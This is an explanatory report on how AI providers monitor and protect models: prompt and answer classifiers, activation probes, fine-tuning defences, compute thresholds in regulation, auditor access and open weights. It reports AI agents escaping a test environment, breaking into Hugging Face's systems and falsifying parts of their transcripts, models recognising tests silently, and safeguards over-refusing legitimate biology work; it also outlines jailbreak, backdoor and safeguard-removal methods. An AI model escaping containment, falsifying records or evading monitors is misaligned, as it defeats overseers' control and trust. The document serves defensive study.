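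Changing the weights can also change what an activation means. One of the two small models that always give the same output multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, and the other multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. For an input of 1, the value in between is 1 in the first model and 10 in the second, so a monitor that raises an alarm above 5 would flag only the second. A provider therefore has to recheck an activation monitor after every fine-tune, whereas a text-only classifier doesn't depend on the model's internal values.

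### Classifiers for prompts and answers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two text classifiers, both separate from the model they protect. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

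*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could spread a harmful request across innocuous material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. The disguise also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

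Each classifier had checked only the prompt or only the answer, so the researchers replaced them with one that checks the answer together with the prompt. This took more compute, so they added a first stage that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. They later replaced that first stage with a probe, a small classifier that uses the protected model's activations. The table compares the four systems, starting with the researchers' own version of the original design.

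| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

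An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer did.

The cost savings are clearer than the gain in robustness. At the original design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions changed. Still, about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no method that worked on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the main programme did find such methods against the system with two text classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

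The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is lower. But the refusals can be concentrated among a few users. If biologists send 1% of the queries and receive all the refusals, 5% of their queries are refused. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by the model's safeguards by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The safeguards continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

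Classifiers can be updated quickly when someone finds a new attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar technique. Anthropic has therefore tried to automate the search for new techniques. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The comparison covered only Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons.

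### Probes on activations

In its simplest form, a probe computes a probability of harm at each token t,

p_t = σ(w · x_t + b),

where x_t holds the model's activations, w and b come from training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x_t, so the extra cost is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

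Training such a probe is awkward because the label applies to a whole exchange, while the harm may appear only near the end. If a harmful and a harmless exchange have the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the loss by

exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the probe's score before σ, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If three tokens score −2, −2 and 3, their weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises a confident false alarm heavily.

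The probe in the final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The combination worked better than either score alone or a pair of text classifiers. The mistakes of the probe and a text classifier also overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. So at least for these harms, a simple calculation can extract useful information from activations. But on its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

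*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its results informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The table compares a basic probe, the probe they selected, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier.

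| | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks within long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

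The basic probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. If an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and the surrounding 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as without the attack. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, since a long harmless text has more chances to produce a high score. One probe that added up maximum scores missed no long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

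Even the selected probe would raise too many false alarms on its own. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary short prompts, only about one flagged prompt in 78 would be an attack at the error rates in the table. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, combining the probe with a language model in this way produced fewer errors than the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large, and fewer than 10% of prompts had to be sent on. They also warn that none of this greatly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

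### Translating activations into text

Each of these probes detects one kind of harm that its designers chose in advance. Translating activations into ordinary language could also reveal problems nobody was looking for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models for this. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed vector match the original.

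This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable, so it could in principle produce a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader misses. However, the descriptions became more informative during training. They also helped Anthropic discover, before it released Claude Opus 4.6, that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, and anyone relying on the descriptions would need to do the same.

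*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools of this kind, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

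Written reasoning can still reveal a lot if someone checks it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor for written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Developers therefore need to monitor their internal tests as well as their public services, even though the tests involve no outside users.

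### Fine-tuning services

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can check the training data, restrict the training, test the result and monitor its later use. Screening the data can't catch every problem, because even harmless data can weaken safety training. Hossain and colleagues also cite work in which a customer's data made a model harmful but passed the provider's filters, for example because the harmful behaviour appeared only with a trigger or because only a small share of the examples were harmful.

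The provider can also control the training itself, for example by limiting how much it changes the opening words of the model's answers. It can add safety examples to the customer's data or repair the model after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues note that both kinds of defence assume central control over fine-tuning, so a developer can't enforce them on open weights.

Testing after each update catches problems that the data didn't reveal. Testing only the original model isn't enough, because Bakman and colleagues proved that querying a model can't establish how it will behave after an update. But tests of the updated model can also miss a backdoor. If the trigger is one word out of 100,000, trying 1,000 different words at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and a trigger made of several words is even harder to find.

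Examining the weights may narrow the search for hidden behaviours. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, that the researchers had trained into the models. However, selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

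A backdoor that gets past all these checks still has to produce a harmful answer on the provider's servers, where an output classifier can block it. The provider should therefore keep its ordinary monitors running on customers' models.

### Whether compute measures a change in behaviour

A regulator also has to decide which modifications matter. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the market. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other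 general-purpose models.

This threshold is far above the compute needed to remove safeguards. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about two trillion tokens, so a full fine-tune would need about 667 billion tokens to cross it. Qi, Panda and colleagues broke that model's safeguards with six gradient steps on a set of 100 examples. Even if every step had used all 100 examples, at 500 tokens each, the total would be 300,000 tokens, about 2.2 million times fewer than the threshold.

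The heaviest attack on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* was also about 600 times below the line. It used 305 million tokens on models that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on 550 billion. Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights takes no training, and neither does a jailbreak.

A large modification, by contrast, may have little effect on safeguards. A company could use more than a third of the original compute to teach a model new languages while taking care to preserve its refusals. So compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. It is a more reasonable way to decide who should have to document a model, which is much of what the provider's duties involve. Compute is easy to count, and a company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold.

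Other rules use different criteria. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Poireault reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak technique. The government was responding to what users could get a model to do without modifying its weights.

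A rule meant to protect safeguards could require new safety tests after any modification, however small. It would apply to far more people, including hobbyists who fine-tune a model at home, and regulators would struggle to enforce it. Its effectiveness would also depend on the quality of the tests. As a compromise, the rule could make companies that offer fine-tuning or host modified models responsible for testing, since they can run the tests and are easier to find.

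### Access for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually get less access than the developer's own staff, and sometimes they can only send prompts. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that sending prompts isn't enough. They recommend that auditors also get access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, and to information about how the developer built and tested it.

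Later experiments strengthen their case. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning usually recovered more unlearned knowledge than prompts did, so an auditor who can only send prompts could greatly underestimate how much of that knowledge a model retains. That auditor also can't test whether a model stays safe after an update, or compare its neurons with those of an earlier version.

The investigation of the OpenAI incident shows how limited access can be. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, spent six days at the company and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and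 OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could rerun the model with a changed context to see what had caused its behaviour.

The most serious objection to deeper access is security. Each additional person who can copy a model's weights makes a leak more likely, and no one can monitor a model once it has leaked. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their experiments without releasing the weights. An auditor could then fine-tune a model and test the result without holding a copy. These arrangements greatly reduce the risk of theft but still expose trade secrets, which contracts can protect only in part.

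Companies can also object that access to activations is of little use while the tools for interpreting them are unreliable. According to Henry, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long reasoning and complex tasks. These limits are a good reason not to base a verdict on activations alone, but they don't count against fine-tuning tests, which don't require interpreting activations.

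An auditor who depends on the company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Any one organisation is harder to ignore when several are involved, but the plan is voluntary, so the company can still choose the organisations and end the arrangement.

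### Downloaded weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't monitor the prompts, activations or fine-tuning, and can't switch off the copy. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore recommends testing an open-weight model before release against tampering through prompts, internal representations and weights. After release, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to use it.

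Other companies can still monitor some use of open models. Many people run these models on rented servers or through a hosting company's interface. The hosting company can see prompts and answers just as a closed provider can, and it can apply the same classifiers. Websites that distribute models can take down copies advertised as having their safeguards removed. These measures don't cover a copy on an attacker's own computer, and an attacker can avoid hosts that monitor.

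Attackers are already using open models. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a rise in attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen the increase since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

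Resellers matter here because they sell access to models that a company still runs. The company can see the prompts but may not know who is sending them, and if it closes a customer's account, the customer can buy access from another reseller. The NCSC's account doesn't state what share of the attacks used open models or whether the attackers had removed any safeguards. Hacking requests often look like ordinary security work, so a model may help with them even if no one has tampered with it.

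The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no capability that a typical attacker would lack. The organisations they target can therefore still protect themselves by fixing those weaknesses and monitoring their own networks. This works whichever model an attacker uses, but only against hacking. There is no equivalent patch against someone who uses a downloaded model to write harassment or plan a biological attack.
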